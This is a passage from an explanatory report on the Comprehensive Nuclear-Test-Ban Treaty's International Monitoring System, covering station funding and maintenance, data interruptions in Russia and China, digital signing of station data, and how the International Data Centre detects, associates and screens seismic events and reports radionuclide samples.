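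The United States, China, Germany, Japan and Sweden have no facility agreements. The United States hosts more facilities than any other country, so a network can evidently run without these agreements where the host is willing and has the money.

These agreements probably matter more where a station needs outside help. Indonesia hosts six auxiliary seismic stations (CTBTO, 2025). Its agreement came into force in April 2025, and two of the stations resumed operations that year. The agreement wasn't the only reason, because the CTBTO also sent engineers to both stations and urgently bought equipment for them.

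### Who pays for a station

The CTBTO uses its members' yearly contributions to support the operators of primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations once the stations are certified. By mid-2025 it had contracts or similar arrangements for 170 certified stations and xenon systems. The operator doesn't have to come from the host state. For example, the United States runs hydroacoustic station HA08 on Diego Garcia, a British territory in the Indian Ocean.

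The host of an auxiliary seismic station, by contrast, pays to operate, maintain and guard it. The CTBTO pays only to authenticate the data and send them to Vienna. Most of that money goes to a computer that connects the station to the network and digitally signs its data, and to a backup power supply.

This is cheap for the CTBTO, and it works reasonably well where the station belongs to a national or international earthquake network that would maintain it anyway. In poorer countries, a station often belongs to no such network. When something breaks, the operator may have neither a spare part nor the money to buy one.

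Donors fill some of the gaps. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for work on auxiliary stations in developing countries. In 2025 the CTBTO acted to stabilise stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka and bought new equipment for Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. It also gave member states options for how to treat auxiliary stations in future, with the cost of each.

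The auxiliary network had the lowest data availability in 2024, but it was less than four percentage points behind the primary seismic network, which the CTBTO does pay for. CTBTO funding alone isn't enough to keep a station running. Outages at auxiliary stations also do less harm, because the IMS doesn't rely on these stations for detection.

### Old equipment on a flat budget

The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, split between currencies to limit its exposure to exchange rates. The CTBTO counts one euro as one dollar, for an official total of $139.3 million. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the budget was worth about $149 million.

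The member states agreed to "zero nominal growth" in the budget for 2026 and 2027, with no allowance for inflation. The 2026 total is the same as in 2025, so it will buy less if prices rise. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of the contributions members owed for the year, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 members had paid in full.

The timing is bad because much of the network is getting old. From 1997 to 2025 the member states gave the CTBTO about $3.15 billion, of which $558 million went into a fund for installing and upgrading stations. The CTBTO saved money by keeping major equipment in use longer than planned, but it warns in its annual report for 2025 that it can't go on running equipment that has outlived its useful life.

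The CTBTO now replaces station equipment according to risk, starting with parts that fail often or whose failure would stop a station for a long time. It leaves sturdier parts in place past their planned lifetime. In 2025 it worked on 62 replacement projects at certified facilities and finished 13. It also made 18 urgent purchases for facilities that had stopped working properly or were about to.

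After a major equipment change at a station, the CTBTO has to check that the station still meets the requirements, a step it calls revalidation. In 2025 it revalidated ten stations and one xenon system but certified only one new station. Most of the work on the network is now maintaining existing stations.

Member states gave up their claim to $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023, including $9.9 million for maintaining and renewing the IMS. That money helps for 2026 and 2027, but it is not regular income, and stations will keep ageing after it is spent.

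### The cable at Diego Garcia

A single fault can disable part of a station for years. A hydrophone station normally has two groups of three hydrophones, according to the CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026). HA08 has one group north of Diego Garcia and one south. It had worked since 2000 when, in March 2014, the cable to the northern group broke 189 km from shore, at a depth of more than 1.5 km. The southern group kept working, but the northern hydrophones lost power and sent no data for 12 years.

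The CTBTO's hydroacoustics team searched for a workable repair with the help of independent experts, Haralabus reports in a conference poster. It was unclear whether a repair made sense, because nobody could tell if the hydrophones still worked without first raising the cable, and a ship able to do that is expensive to hire. In 2025 the CTBTO tested the shore end of the cable, ordered a new section and checked that a candidate ship was suitable.

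The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes the 2026 repair. A cable ship loaded its equipment in Singapore and sailed to the site via Sri Lanka. The crew lowered a grapnel, a hooked anchor that cuts the cable and holds on to one end. They first raised the end leading to the hydrophones, connected it to test equipment on board and found that the hydrophones still worked. They then recovered the other end, closed the gap with new and better-armoured cable, and lowered the repaired cable to the seabed. Data from the northern group reached Vienna again on 17 June.

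All 11 hydroacoustic stations were then fully operational, which no other part of the IMS has achieved. The CTBTO argues from this repair that old stations should be mended instead of rebuilt, and the survival of the hydrophones supports that. But the work depended on help from the United States and the United Kingdom, with further support from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia, so a station that mattered less to a wealthy government might have waited even longer.

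The CTBTO is also trying to make future repairs easier. Engineers have successfully tested a prototype latch that would let them detach one underwater unit without disturbing the others. It isn't in service yet.

### When a host stops sending data

The cable at HA08 broke by accident, but a host state can also interrupt data from its stations on purpose, and CTBTO staff in Vienna may find it hard to tell whether it has done so.

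On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The Russian nuclear company Rosatom said its staff had been working on a radioisotope power source for a rocket engine. American officials suspected the explosion involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Within two days the IMS radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August.

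Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, said the operators of the first two stations had reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the accident was none of the CTBTO's business and that sending data was voluntary for every country. On 20 August the CTBTO announced that Dubna and Kirov were working again and were sending the missing data.

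It would be a remarkable coincidence if technical faults had stopped four radionuclide stations in one country within days of a radioactive release, though it is possible. Ryabkov's reply makes a deliberate stoppage seem more likely, although no public evidence proves that anyone ordered one. He was right that the CTBTO's job is to detect nuclear explosions, and an accident with a missile engine isn't a nuclear test. His claim that sending the data was voluntary is weaker. The treaty was not yet in force, but Russia's facility agreement had been in force since December 2006, and the CTBTO says these agreements include an undertaking to send data.

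The American complaint about China concerned a much longer interruption. In April 2020 the US State Department, in its yearly report on arms control compliance, accused China of frequently blocking data from its IMS stations. The Chinese foreign ministry called the criticism groundless and said China had always met its international commitments.

The CTBTO's account supports part of the American complaint. The organization said that data from all five certified Chinese stations stopped in 2018, after testing and certification were complete, and resumed in August 2019. Contracts for running the stations after certification were still being negotiated at the time. The interruption ended more than seven months before the State Department published its accusation. A disagreement over contracts could explain it as well as a wish to hide something could, and China had no facility agreement that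 obliged it to keep sending data.

Neither episode ended the technical cooperation. Floyd told Chernenko that he had visited Russia's newest IMS station in early 2026, and he praised the Russian specialists who run the stations. In 2025 the CTBTO held a course for Russian station operators in Dubna, and work was under way to replace equipment at several Russian stations, including Bilibino. In China that year, the CTBTO certified infrasound station IS16, visited two radionuclide stations for maintenance and worked on replacements at the seismic stations in Hailar and Lanzhou.

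In 2019 the CTBTO had few ways to put pressure on a host country. It could contact the operator, offer technical help and tell the other members that data were missing. The Preparatory Commission's founding text penalises late payment but not withholding data. Once the treaty is in force, Article V will let the member states suspend some of a state's rights or bring the case to the United Nations. Either step would be a political decision, and Russia or China could veto any action by the Security Council.

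Stations in other countries offer some protection against a host withholding data, but more for seismic signals than for radioactive ones. A host can't hide a large explosion by switching off its seismometers, because foreign ones will record it. But radioactive gas and dust from a country as large as Russia may drift for days before they reach a foreign station, and by then there may be too little left to measure.

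## Proving that data are genuine and sending them to Vienna

A host state that wanted to hide a nuclear test could keep its IMS station running and send false data, which would be less conspicuous than switching the station off. The station's operators may work for the government that other states suspect, so those states need a reason to trust the data.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied this problem in 1996, while diplomats were finishing the treaty. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* warned that the network would need other countries' trust as well as good sensors, and that nobody had clearly stated which threats it should withstand. Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many members.

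The simpler alternative is a secret key that the sender and the receiver share. But anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one. The CTBTO has more than 180 member states, and if all of them held the key, a government accused of testing could claim that another member had forged the evidence. Public-key signatures avoid this by using one key to sign and a different one to check.

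### How a digital signature works

Each signing device has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The device first reduces a block of data to a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one digit of the data changes. It then uses the hash and the private key to calculate a signature, which it attaches to the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data. Calculating the private key from the public one would take impractically long.

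A signature doesn't hide the data, so the host can still read everything that leaves its territory.

Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* is the fullest public account of how such a system came about. It describes a project that began in 1999 at an unnamed international organisation, whose worldwide stations, sensors in the earth and oceans, and national data centres all fit the CTBTO. The organisation chose an American standard called DSS over the better-known RSA method because RSA keys can also be used to encrypt messages, and several governments did not want to be responsible for spreading encryption technology around the world. DSS keys, at least in principle, can only be used to sign data and check signatures.

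### From the sensor to the data centre

At a seismic station, a digitiser measures the seismometer's voltage many times a second and records the values with the time. The equipment then packs the data into frames in a format the CTBTO developed, Continuous Data Protocol 1.1. A frame contains subframes, each holding data from one channel, such as the vertical motion at one seismometer.

According to the *CD1.1 User Manual* from Güralp Systems, a maker of seismic instruments, a hardware device holds the private key, signs a hash of each subframe or frame, and adds the signature to the data. Crawford and Chadwick say the signature takes up 40 bytes of each frame. The data also contain information that exposes replays, so an attacker can't pass off a recording of a quiet day as data from the day of a test.

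Radionuclide stations measure samples over longer periods and send their results by email. The original design used S/MIME, a standard for secure email, to sign these messages.

At the data centre, software looks up the station's public key, checks the signature and alerts the staff if the check fails. Member states can repeat the check at their own data centres, so they don't have to rely on Vienna's result.

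The designers wanted to sign data as close to the sensor as possible, so that the evidence would stay reliable even if nothing between the signing device and Vienna could be trusted. According to the CTBTO's *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025), some stations send data over radio or satellite links that it classes as untrusted. In ten national subnetworks, a member state collects data from several stations and forwards them to Vienna. The state can delay signed data at its own hub, but it can't change them there without making the signatures invalid.

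Signing data at the exact point of measurement was impractical for some instruments deep underground or on the seabed. Their data have to travel some distance unprotected before they are signed.

### Who issues and renews the keys

A signature is useful only if the person checking it has the right public key. Someone who passed off a false key as a station's own could forge data that would pass the check. Craft argued in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (1997) that signatures would therefore need a trusted system for creating and distributing keys.

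The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular station. This gives great power to whoever issues the certificates. The designers considered threshold cryptography, which splits the power to sign among several people so that none of them can sign alone. They rejected it because researchers had found ways for a small group to cheat the others, and because no practical version existed for DSS.

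They settled instead on a procedure that relies on people. A team at the station generates the key pair and sends the public key to a key management centre, in messages signed by observers at the site. Authorised officers at the centre check the signatures and confirm that the observers were there. The centre issues the certificate only if a minimum number of officers approve, for example three out of five. This is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, since someone who controlled the central signing key could issue certificates without the officers' approval.

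Station operators now do part of this work. In April 2026 the CTBTO held a three-day course in Vienna for the operators who look after stations' keys. It taught them to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them on several makes of digitiser. The person who creates a station's key may therefore work for the host state. The original design included observers to make that acceptable, but the course announcement does not mention them.

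Keys also need replacing. The original design gave them a life of at least five years and proposed that a station use its old key to sign the request for a new certificate, then keep using that key until the certificate arrived. Some equipment could not store two key pairs and would have to switch to the new key at once, so its data could not be verified until the certificate arrived.

### Commands sent to a station

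Operators can control stations and update their software remotely, so a forged command could do as much damage as forged data. In the 1996 paper *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos proposed that commands should carry public-key signatures too.

In the system that Crawford and Chadwick describe, each station checked the sender's certificate and ignored any command it couldn't verify. Some stations had to rely on a stored list to check whether a certificate had been cancelled, so a person who had lost their authorisation could still command them until the list was updated. The designers wanted to require more than one person to issue the same command, but they had not yet built that function. As a partial safeguard, they limited how many stations any one person could command.

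### Tamper detection and calibration

Signatures do not protect against interference with the equipment before the data reach the signing device. Equipment enclosures therefore have tamper detectors, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*. If someone opens an enclosure, the station adds a warning to the data it sends. Ordinary maintenance sets off the same warning, so staff compare warnings with the published maintenance plans. A host's interference with a sensor would therefore be hardest to detect during a scheduled repair.

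Physical security varies by station. Some stations are on military bases where visitors need permits and escorts, while others have a history of vandalism. Being on a base protects a station from vandals and foreign saboteurs, but not from the host country's own armed forces.

Calibration deals with instruments that give wrong readings because they have aged or someone has changed their settings. The CTBTO has software that compares a station's seismic or sound sensors with a reference instrument, and in 2025 it prepared to add this to the software that stations run. It also works with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures to tie readings to standard units. Specialists at a 2025 CTBTO conference still found important gaps, especially in calibrating sensors on site. The radionuclide laboratories take proficiency tests, which check the quality of their measurements.

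### The communications network

The Global Communications Infrastructure connects 273 sites in nearly 100 countries by satellite, mobile phone network, internet and land line. Vienna receives about 32 gigabytes of data a day, and a larger volume goes out to member states. The incoming data average about 3 megabits a second, less than many high-definition video streams, and a single station typically needs 2 to 150 kilobits a second. The difficulty is keeping the links running in deserts, on islands and in Antarctica.

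The CTBTO set out its requirements in 2025, when it was looking for companies that could run the next version of the network:

| What it measures | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Availability of each site's connection | More than 99.5% |
| Station data that reach Vienna over a year | At least 98% |
| Station data that arrive within five minutes | At least 97% |
| Round trip between Vienna and a station | Less than 1 second |
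| Response to a fault in the central network | Within 24 hours |
| Response to a fault at a remote site | Within 2 weeks |

In 2025 the network's availability was 96.6 per cent, equivalent to every site losing its connection for about 12 days. The CTBTO blames most of the shortfall on long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6 per cent. The adjusted figure is a fair test of the contractor, but it leaves out outages that affect the data analysts in Vienna receive.

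An outage usually delays data instead of destroying them. The station stores its recordings and sends them when the link returns, giving priority to new data. A signature made at the time of recording remains valid, so late data can be as trustworthy as data that arrive on time if nobody has misused the key in the meantime.

The CTBTO has no staff at the remote sites. It relies on local contacts, who help out of goodwill and may not be familiar with the equipment. They can look for damage, restart a device or swap a part if someone sends clear instructions. If nobody lives at the station, they have to travel there first.

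A single contractor runs the network for about ten years at a time. The CTBTO's *Contract signed for Global* records that the first contract, in 1998, was worth $70 million and went to the partnership Hughes Olivetti Telecom. The third and current contract ends on 30 June 2028. Hughes (2018) announced that it had finished a network of about 260 sites for an unnamed multinational organisation with European headquarters. The description fits the CTBTO.

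The next contractor will have to move every site to the new network by mid-2028 without interrupting the data. The CTBTO also wants every station connected to a backup data centre in case it loses the one in Vienna. A few serious outages have already disrupted its processing. It is also interested in low-orbit satellites.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the data have not changed since a device with the right private key signed them, but not that the sensor was measuring the real world. Someone could disconnect a seismometer and feed an old recording into the digitiser, which would add the current time and a valid signature. At a radionuclide station, someone could filter the air before it reached the sampler.

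Tamper detectors and calibration make it harder to falsify a station's data, but the best protection is that other stations record the same event, as *Putting the CTBT into practice* also points out. Falsifying the data would hide a large explosion no better than switching off the station would. Inventing an explosion would be harder still, because the false signal would need matching signals at foreign stations, each arriving at the right moment.

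This protection is weakest for small explosions and radioactive gas, which stations abroad may not detect. In these cases, other states depend much more on the tamper detectors and on the people who look after the equipment.

Someone who stole a private key could sign false data without touching the sensor. Keeping the key inside a hardware device makes theft harder, and the key management centre can cancel the certificate once it learns of a theft. Until then, the false data would pass every signature check and could be detected only by comparing them with data from other stations.

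A signature also cannot make a host keep sending data, and some Russian stations stopped doing so in 2019. It does make a gap in the data harder to hide, because nobody without the key can fill it with convincing data.

Crawford and Chadwick thought that human and technical mistakes might be a greater threat than deliberate attacks. The system took a lot of work to run, and many users struggled to understand public-key cryptography. Users who understood it were satisfied that it worked but disliked the work involved, while those who did not tended to think it wasn't worth the trouble.

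### How many stations sign, and plans for new cryptography

Few figures exist on how many stations send validly signed data. Crawford and Chadwick wrote, in 2003 or soon after, that only a quarter to a third of stations were sending signed data. The CTBTO now says that the data from each station contain a signature. That describes how the system should work, but without a published figure for how often the signatures pass the check, outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence would stand up in a dispute.

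The CTBTO is preparing to replace the system that manages its keys. In April 2026 it invited bids for the work in *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026). The contractor is to install new software and hardware security modules (devices that protect keys) and move the existing certificates to the new system. Only companies that sign a non-disclosure agreement can see the technical requirements, so it is not publicly clear whether the CTBTO plans to adopt signatures that could withstand a future quantum computer, which might be able to work out today's private keys from the public ones.

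On-site inspections may need a different kind of signature, because their data can be confidential. In a poster for a CTBTO conference, Mukhortova proposes signatures that only chosen parties, such as the CTBTO and the inspected state, can check. Some versions could be converted into ordinary signatures if the parties later needed to show the data to others. The CTBTO has not adopted this proposal.

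## Turning signals into bulletins

The stations send the IDC continuous recordings, mostly of background noise. Software and human analysts use these to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). The REB for 2024 contains 34,849 events, or about 95 a day, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*.

### Detecting a signal

The IDC's seismic detector compares the strength of the ground motion now with its strength over the recent past:

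ratio = short-term average ÷ long-term average

The short-term average covers roughly the latest second and the long-term average roughly the latest minute. When the ratio of the short-term to the long-term average passes a set threshold, the software records a detection. *Seismic noise suppression* (Kitov, 2026) uses a long window of 60 seconds and a threshold of 4.

Suppose the ground at a quiet station has moved by an average of 2 nanometres over the past minute. A weak P-wave arrives and raises the average for the latest second to 9 nanometres. The ratio of the two averages is 4.5, which is high enough for the software to record a detection. On a windy day, the background might be 5 nanometres, and the same wave would raise the short-term average to only about 10. The software would miss the wave because the ratio would be only 2. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also pick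 up much more noise.

This detector works for almost any signal because it ignores the shape of the wave, but for the same reason it can't tell a distant explosion from a nearby disturbance of the same strength. It also fails when the background is very strong. Kitov writes that the largest earthquakes blind the network for several minutes, over an area that can be thousands of kilometres wide.

For each detection, the software measures the time and strength and, where the station allows, the direction the wave came from and how fast it crossed the site. Infrasound needs a different detector, which looks for the same pressure wave at several sensors in an array. Wind can be strong at all of them, but it rarely produces matching signals.

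### Combining detections into events

A single detection gives little information about where a wave came from, so the next step is to find detections at different stations that fit one source. Since 2001 the IDC has done this with a program called Global Association, which divides the Earth's surface into cells. The program has an expected travel time for a seismic wave from each cell to each station.

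P-waves take roughly 6 minutes to travel 3,300 km, 10 minutes to travel 6,700 km and 13 minutes to travel 10,000 km. Suppose three stations at these distances from a cell record signals at 12:06, 12:10 and 12:13. Subtracting the travel times gives noon each time, so the signals could have come from one event in that cell at that time. The real calculation requires much closer agreement. Kitov gives the IDC's tolerance for events in the REB as 2 seconds.

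Matching detections to events is difficult because many events happen every day and many detections belong to none of them. The same detection may fit several possible events, and the program has to choose between them using many settings that are slow and difficult to adjust. Sometimes it splits one earthquake into two events or builds an event from unrelated signals.

The IDC runs the association three times, because some data arrive later than others. The results are the three Standard Event Lists, SEL1 to SEL3:

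| Product | What goes into it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic data | 1 hour |
| SEL2 | The same, plus infrasound and auxiliary seismic data | 4 hours |
| SEL3 | The same, plus data that arrived late | 6 hours |
| REB | SEL3 after the analysts' review | About 10 days now, 2 days planned after entry into force |

The software also uses the events in SEL1 to decide which auxiliary stations to ask for recordings, and for which minutes. The IDC receives no other auxiliary data. Infrasound is not included until SEL2 because sound takes hours to travel distances that a P-wave covers in minutes.

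Computers produce the three automatic lists without staff, so entry into force should make little difference to their timing. It should matter more for the REB, which needs analysts. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues show the REB at "48 hours+" on the IDC's timeline in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*. Meeting that timing every day would take more analysts or a better automatic list for them to start from.

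### What the analysts do

Analysts review every event in SEL3. They correct arrival times, add signals that the software missed, separate events that it merged, and reject events that never happened. They then look for events missing from the list. A scanning program suggests some of these, and the analysts find others when they notice a strong signal that isn't linked to any listed event.

The analysts have a lot to correct. For 2013, SEL3 contained 54,327 events, while the analysts' own list, the Late Event Bulletin, contained 42,782. The number of false events in SEL3 was larger than the difference between these totals, because the analysts also added real events. Kitov estimates that only about 60 per cent of the events in the REB start from an event in SEL3.

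Under the IDC's event definition criteria, an event enters the REB only if at least three primary stations detected it and the measurements have a combined weight of at least 4.6. Suppose an arrival time at an array counts for 1, and the direction and speed of the wave count for 0.4 each. Three arrays that supplied all three measurements would give a total of 5.4, which is enough. Three stations that supplied only arrival times would give 3, and the event would stay out of the REB even if the analysts were sure it was real.

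### NET-VISA

In 2025, according to the CTBTO, the member states' working group on verification agreed that analysts should start from the events found by a program called NET-VISA instead of those found by Global Association. Researchers began work on NET-VISA in 2009, after the CTBTO held a workshop on whether machine learning could improve its data processing.

NET-VISA uses Bayesian statistics, a way of weighing how well an explanation fits the evidence together with how likely it was beforehand. It searches for the set of events with the highest value of:

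probability of the events × probability of the detections, given those events

To calculate this, the program needs a model of how events produce detections. The model covers where earthquakes usually happen, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance, and how far measured times and directions usually differ from predictions. It also covers how often each station produces false detections and the rumbling that follows a strong wave. Most of these figures come from events that analysts have confirmed.

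If a station would detect an event of a certain size 80 per cent of the time, and produces a false detection in a given few seconds only 1 per cent of the time, then a detection there at the right moment multiplies the odds that the event happened by 80. If the station detects nothing, the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were, since 20 per cent divided by 99 per cent is roughly a fifth. The program combines these ratios for all the stations. This improves on the usual methods of locating earthquakes, which use only the stations that detected something.

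There are far too many possible sets of events to test them all. NET-VISA therefore proposes events that could explain the detections, then repeatedly reassigns detections between them and adjusts each event. To adjust an event, it tries 100 random positions, times and magnitudes near the current ones and keeps the best. Finally, it deletes the events that explain the detections less well than noise would.

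### How NET-VISA did in tests

From July 2018 to July 2019, the IDC ran both programs on the same detections and compared the results with the REB:

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| REB events that the program missed | 30.3% | 13.6% |
| Automatic events that were not in the REB | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many events, but it hardly reduced the number of events that analysts would have to reject or leave out of the REB. Some of these events were real but recorded too weakly to meet the REB's criteria.

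Analysts also checked some of the extra events by hand. In three days of data they had already reviewed, NET-VISA produced 116 further candidate events. The analysts accepted 42 as real, but only six met the criteria for the REB. In another test, on five days of data, they first removed the events they had found by scanning. NET-VISA then produced 177 candidates, of which 75 were real and 33 qualified for the REB. Most of the candidates in both tests were false, though rejecting a false event is easier than finding a real one from scratch.

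Since January 2018 the analysts have used NET-VISA as an additional scanner after reviewing SEL3. Ali and colleagues compared the 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods of the same length. The Late Event Bulletin contained 4.6 per cent more events after the change, or about seven more a day. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but a natural increase in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation because the number of SEL3 events was falling slightly over the same years.

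Using the analysts' bulletins as the standard favours the old program, because analysts started from its list and were more likely to confirm events it had found. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras point out this bias in *NET-VISA*, and it probably made NET-VISA look worse than it was. Tests against independent catalogues avoid it. In one such catalogue for 2013, NET-VISA recovered more of the well-located events than either SEL3 or the analysts had. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which used Chinese and international catalogues as well as the IDC's, also found NET-VISA generally better than Global Association. However, NET-VISA missed some events that the old program had detected.

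A more worrying objection for a test-ban network is that NET-VISA takes account of where earthquakes usually happen, and a state might test a weapon where there are none. The designers therefore gave every point on Earth some chance of an event, and location has little effect when the signals are clear. The program gave North Korea's 2013 test a score of 821.5, and the quiet location lowered the score by only 12.7. The largest deduction for location in that year's data was 23.8. A deduction of that size could matter much more for a very weak event, whose score might be close to zero.

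Arora, Arora and colleagues tried removing all the information about location. The program then found more of the events in the analysts' bulletins, but it also produced a very large number of spurious events. Treating places more evenly would therefore mean much more work for the CTBTO's analysts.

The version in these early tests recalculated most of its statistics every week from the latest 60 days of data, and some experts worried that a fault in this retraining could disrupt operations. The version that the member states approved relies on about ten years of data instead. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues compared the two over eight weeks. The approved version found only slightly more of the analysts' events, 78 per cent compared with 77. Their combined measure of error, which counts a missed event about ten times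 as heavily as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. The main gain is that the program no longer changes from week to week.

### How complete is the bulletin?

An event can be missing from the REB because nobody found it, or because analysts found it but it didn't meet the criteria. The second case has become much more common. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, report that the share of events in the Late Event Bulletin that failed to reach the REB rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022. The share rose as the network gained stations, probably because more stations let analysts find more small events.

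The criteria date from GSETT-3, the 1990s trial, when they were meant to limit the work for analysts and computers. They look even more dated now that NET-VISA can form credible events that do not satisfy them. When Nikolova and Spiliopoulos applied the criteria to NET-VISA's output, its performance fell by 5 per cent. They argue that the IDC now has enough experience to revise the criteria.

The events that nobody found are harder to count. The best evidence comes from waveform cross-correlation, which uses the recording of a known event as a template. A computer slides the template along new data and calculates at each moment how closely the two match:

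C = Σ(x × y) ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x stands for the values in the template and y for those in the new recording, each measured from its own average. C is 1 when the shapes are identical, whatever their size, and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. A small explosion at the site of a larger one should therefore give a high C even though its waves are much weaker. According to Kitov, the method can find a copy of the template inside computer-generated noise ten times as strong.

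In several experiments, IDC analysts reviewed lists of events produced by cross-correlation and confirmed many that met the IDC's criteria but were missing from the REB. Kitov puts these missing events at 50 to 70 per cent of the number already in the bulletin in one 2026 paper, and at 50 to 100 per cent in the other. If the lower range held everywhere, the REB would grow from about 95 events a day to between 140 and 160.

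These figures can't safely be applied to the whole world, because the experiments covered selected days and areas, and Kitov helped to develop the method he is assessing. The method works best where earthquakes often repeat, because it needs an earlier event close to the new one. The two events can be at most a few kilometres apart for nearby stations, and a few tens of kilometres for distant ones. A test at a new site would have no real template, although Kitov reports that artificial seismograms work almost as well.

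Human review is also essential because an unreviewed list of matches may contain coincidences, especially where the background noise resembles the template. Kitov's reprocessing of June 2020 data, which bears on the American accusation against China, produced 30 events that no analyst had reviewed.

Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that the bulletin misses events that the sensors recorded, because the analysts who confirmed those events applied the IDC's normal rules. Most of the missing events are small, and a state that suspects a particular event can have the data searched again. The CTBTO is preparing cross-correlation software for such requests but does not yet use the method to produce the daily bulletin.

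### Screening out earthquakes

Immediately after the IDC publishes the REB, software screens its events for signs of a natural or non-nuclear cause. The Protocol sets out this screening, which can only remove events from the list and never labels one a nuclear test.

One check is depth, since an event that certainly began far deeper than anyone can drill wasn't a bomb. Another is underwater sound, since an explosion in the ocean would have produced a strong, distinctive signal at the hydrophones.

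The best-known test compares two measures of size. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from P-waves with a period of about a second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from slower waves along the surface with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion is small and sudden, so it puts much of its energy into the fast vibrations. In an earthquake of the same mb, a fault several kilometres long may slip over a second or more. This produces much stronger surface waves, so the earthquake usually has a higher Ms.

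The IDC's original dividing line was:

Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.20

Events clearly above the line count as earthquakes. North Korea's early tests came uncomfortably close to it, and seismologists proposed a more cautious line:

Ms = mb − 0.64

For an event with an mb of 4.5, the original line is at an Ms of 3.4 and the cautious line is at 3.9. An earthquake with that mb and an Ms of 4.3 is well above both lines, so screening removes it. An explosion with the same mb and an Ms of 3.6 is below the cautious line, so it stays in the bulletin, but it is above the original line, which would have put it among the earthquakes. In practice, the software also allows for measurement errors, so an event close to the line stays in the bulletin.

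The comparison is least useful for small events, whose surface waves may be too weak to measure. Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves and can look like explosions, which is one reason to test depth as well.

For small events near a station, seismologists can instead use the ratio of P-waves to S-waves. The IDC calculates this ratio but does not use it to screen events. According to Villagrán and colleagues, the member states' working group decided that doing so would increase the risk of removing a real explosion.

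Each event ends up in one of four categories. The shares are those that Villagrán and colleagues expect in a typical year:

| Category | Meaning | Share of the REB |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | The software could not apply any of the tests | 19% |
| Not screened out | The software applied at least one test, and none indicated a non-nuclear cause | 14% |
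| Screened out | At least one test indicated a non-nuclear cause | 32% |

The screened bulletin leaves out only the last group, so it still contains about 68 per cent of the events. Roughly 5,000 events a year are categorised as "not screened out". The last known nuclear test was in 2017, so nearly all of these must be earthquakes or industrial blasts, and being listed is not in itself a reason to suspect an event.

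Screening removes about 95 per cent of events above mb 6, but only about 45 per cent of those between mb 3.5 and 4. The lower limit for screening, mb 3.5, corresponds to an explosion of about 110 tonnes in rock that transmits seismic waves well. Below that, the IDC leaves it entirely to member states to tell explosions from earthquakes.

Few of them seem to rely on the screened version. In 2025 the IDC had 117 subscriptions to the REB and only 15 to the screened bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues note that the IDC's courses for national data centres do not teach screening, which may be part of the reason. The screened bulletin also still contains two-thirds of the events, so it doesn't save its readers much work.

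### Reports on radioactive samples

Radionuclide data take longer to produce than seismic data because a station has to collect enough material to measure. A particle station usually draws air through a filter for a day, lets short-lived natural radioactivity decay for up to another day, and then measures the filter for about a day. The result can therefore reach Vienna three days after sampling began.

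The detector counts the gamma rays at each energy. A peak at 662 kiloelectronvolts, for example, points to caesium-137. Software finds the peaks, matches them to isotopes and calculates how much of each was in the air. The IDC publishes this as an Automatic Radionuclide Report. An analyst then checks whether the peaks are real and correctly identified, and the corrected version becomes the Reviewed Radionuclide Report.

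For particle samples, the five levels mentioned earlier have these meanings:

| Level | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only natural radioactivity, in normal amounts |
| 2 | Only natural radioactivity, but in unusual amounts |
| 3 | Man-made isotopes relevant to the treaty, in amounts normal for the station |
| 4 | One relevant man-made isotope in an unusual amount |
| 5 | Several relevant man-made isotopes in unusual amounts, at least one of them a product of nuclear fission |

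Each station's own history determines what counts as unusual. A station that often catches old caesium-137 in windblown dust would record it as level 3, while the same amount elsewhere could be level 4. This prevents frequent false alarms but makes a small release harder to notice at a station with a high background. Even a level 5 detection can come from a civil source.

Xenon raises this problem most often. To learn more about the normal background, the CTBTO runs three mobile xenon systems in Japan, at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka. The CTBTO moved the third to Fukuoka, where it began operating in January 2025. The measurements also help test the weather models that the IDC uses to trace the gas.

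### Following the wind backwards

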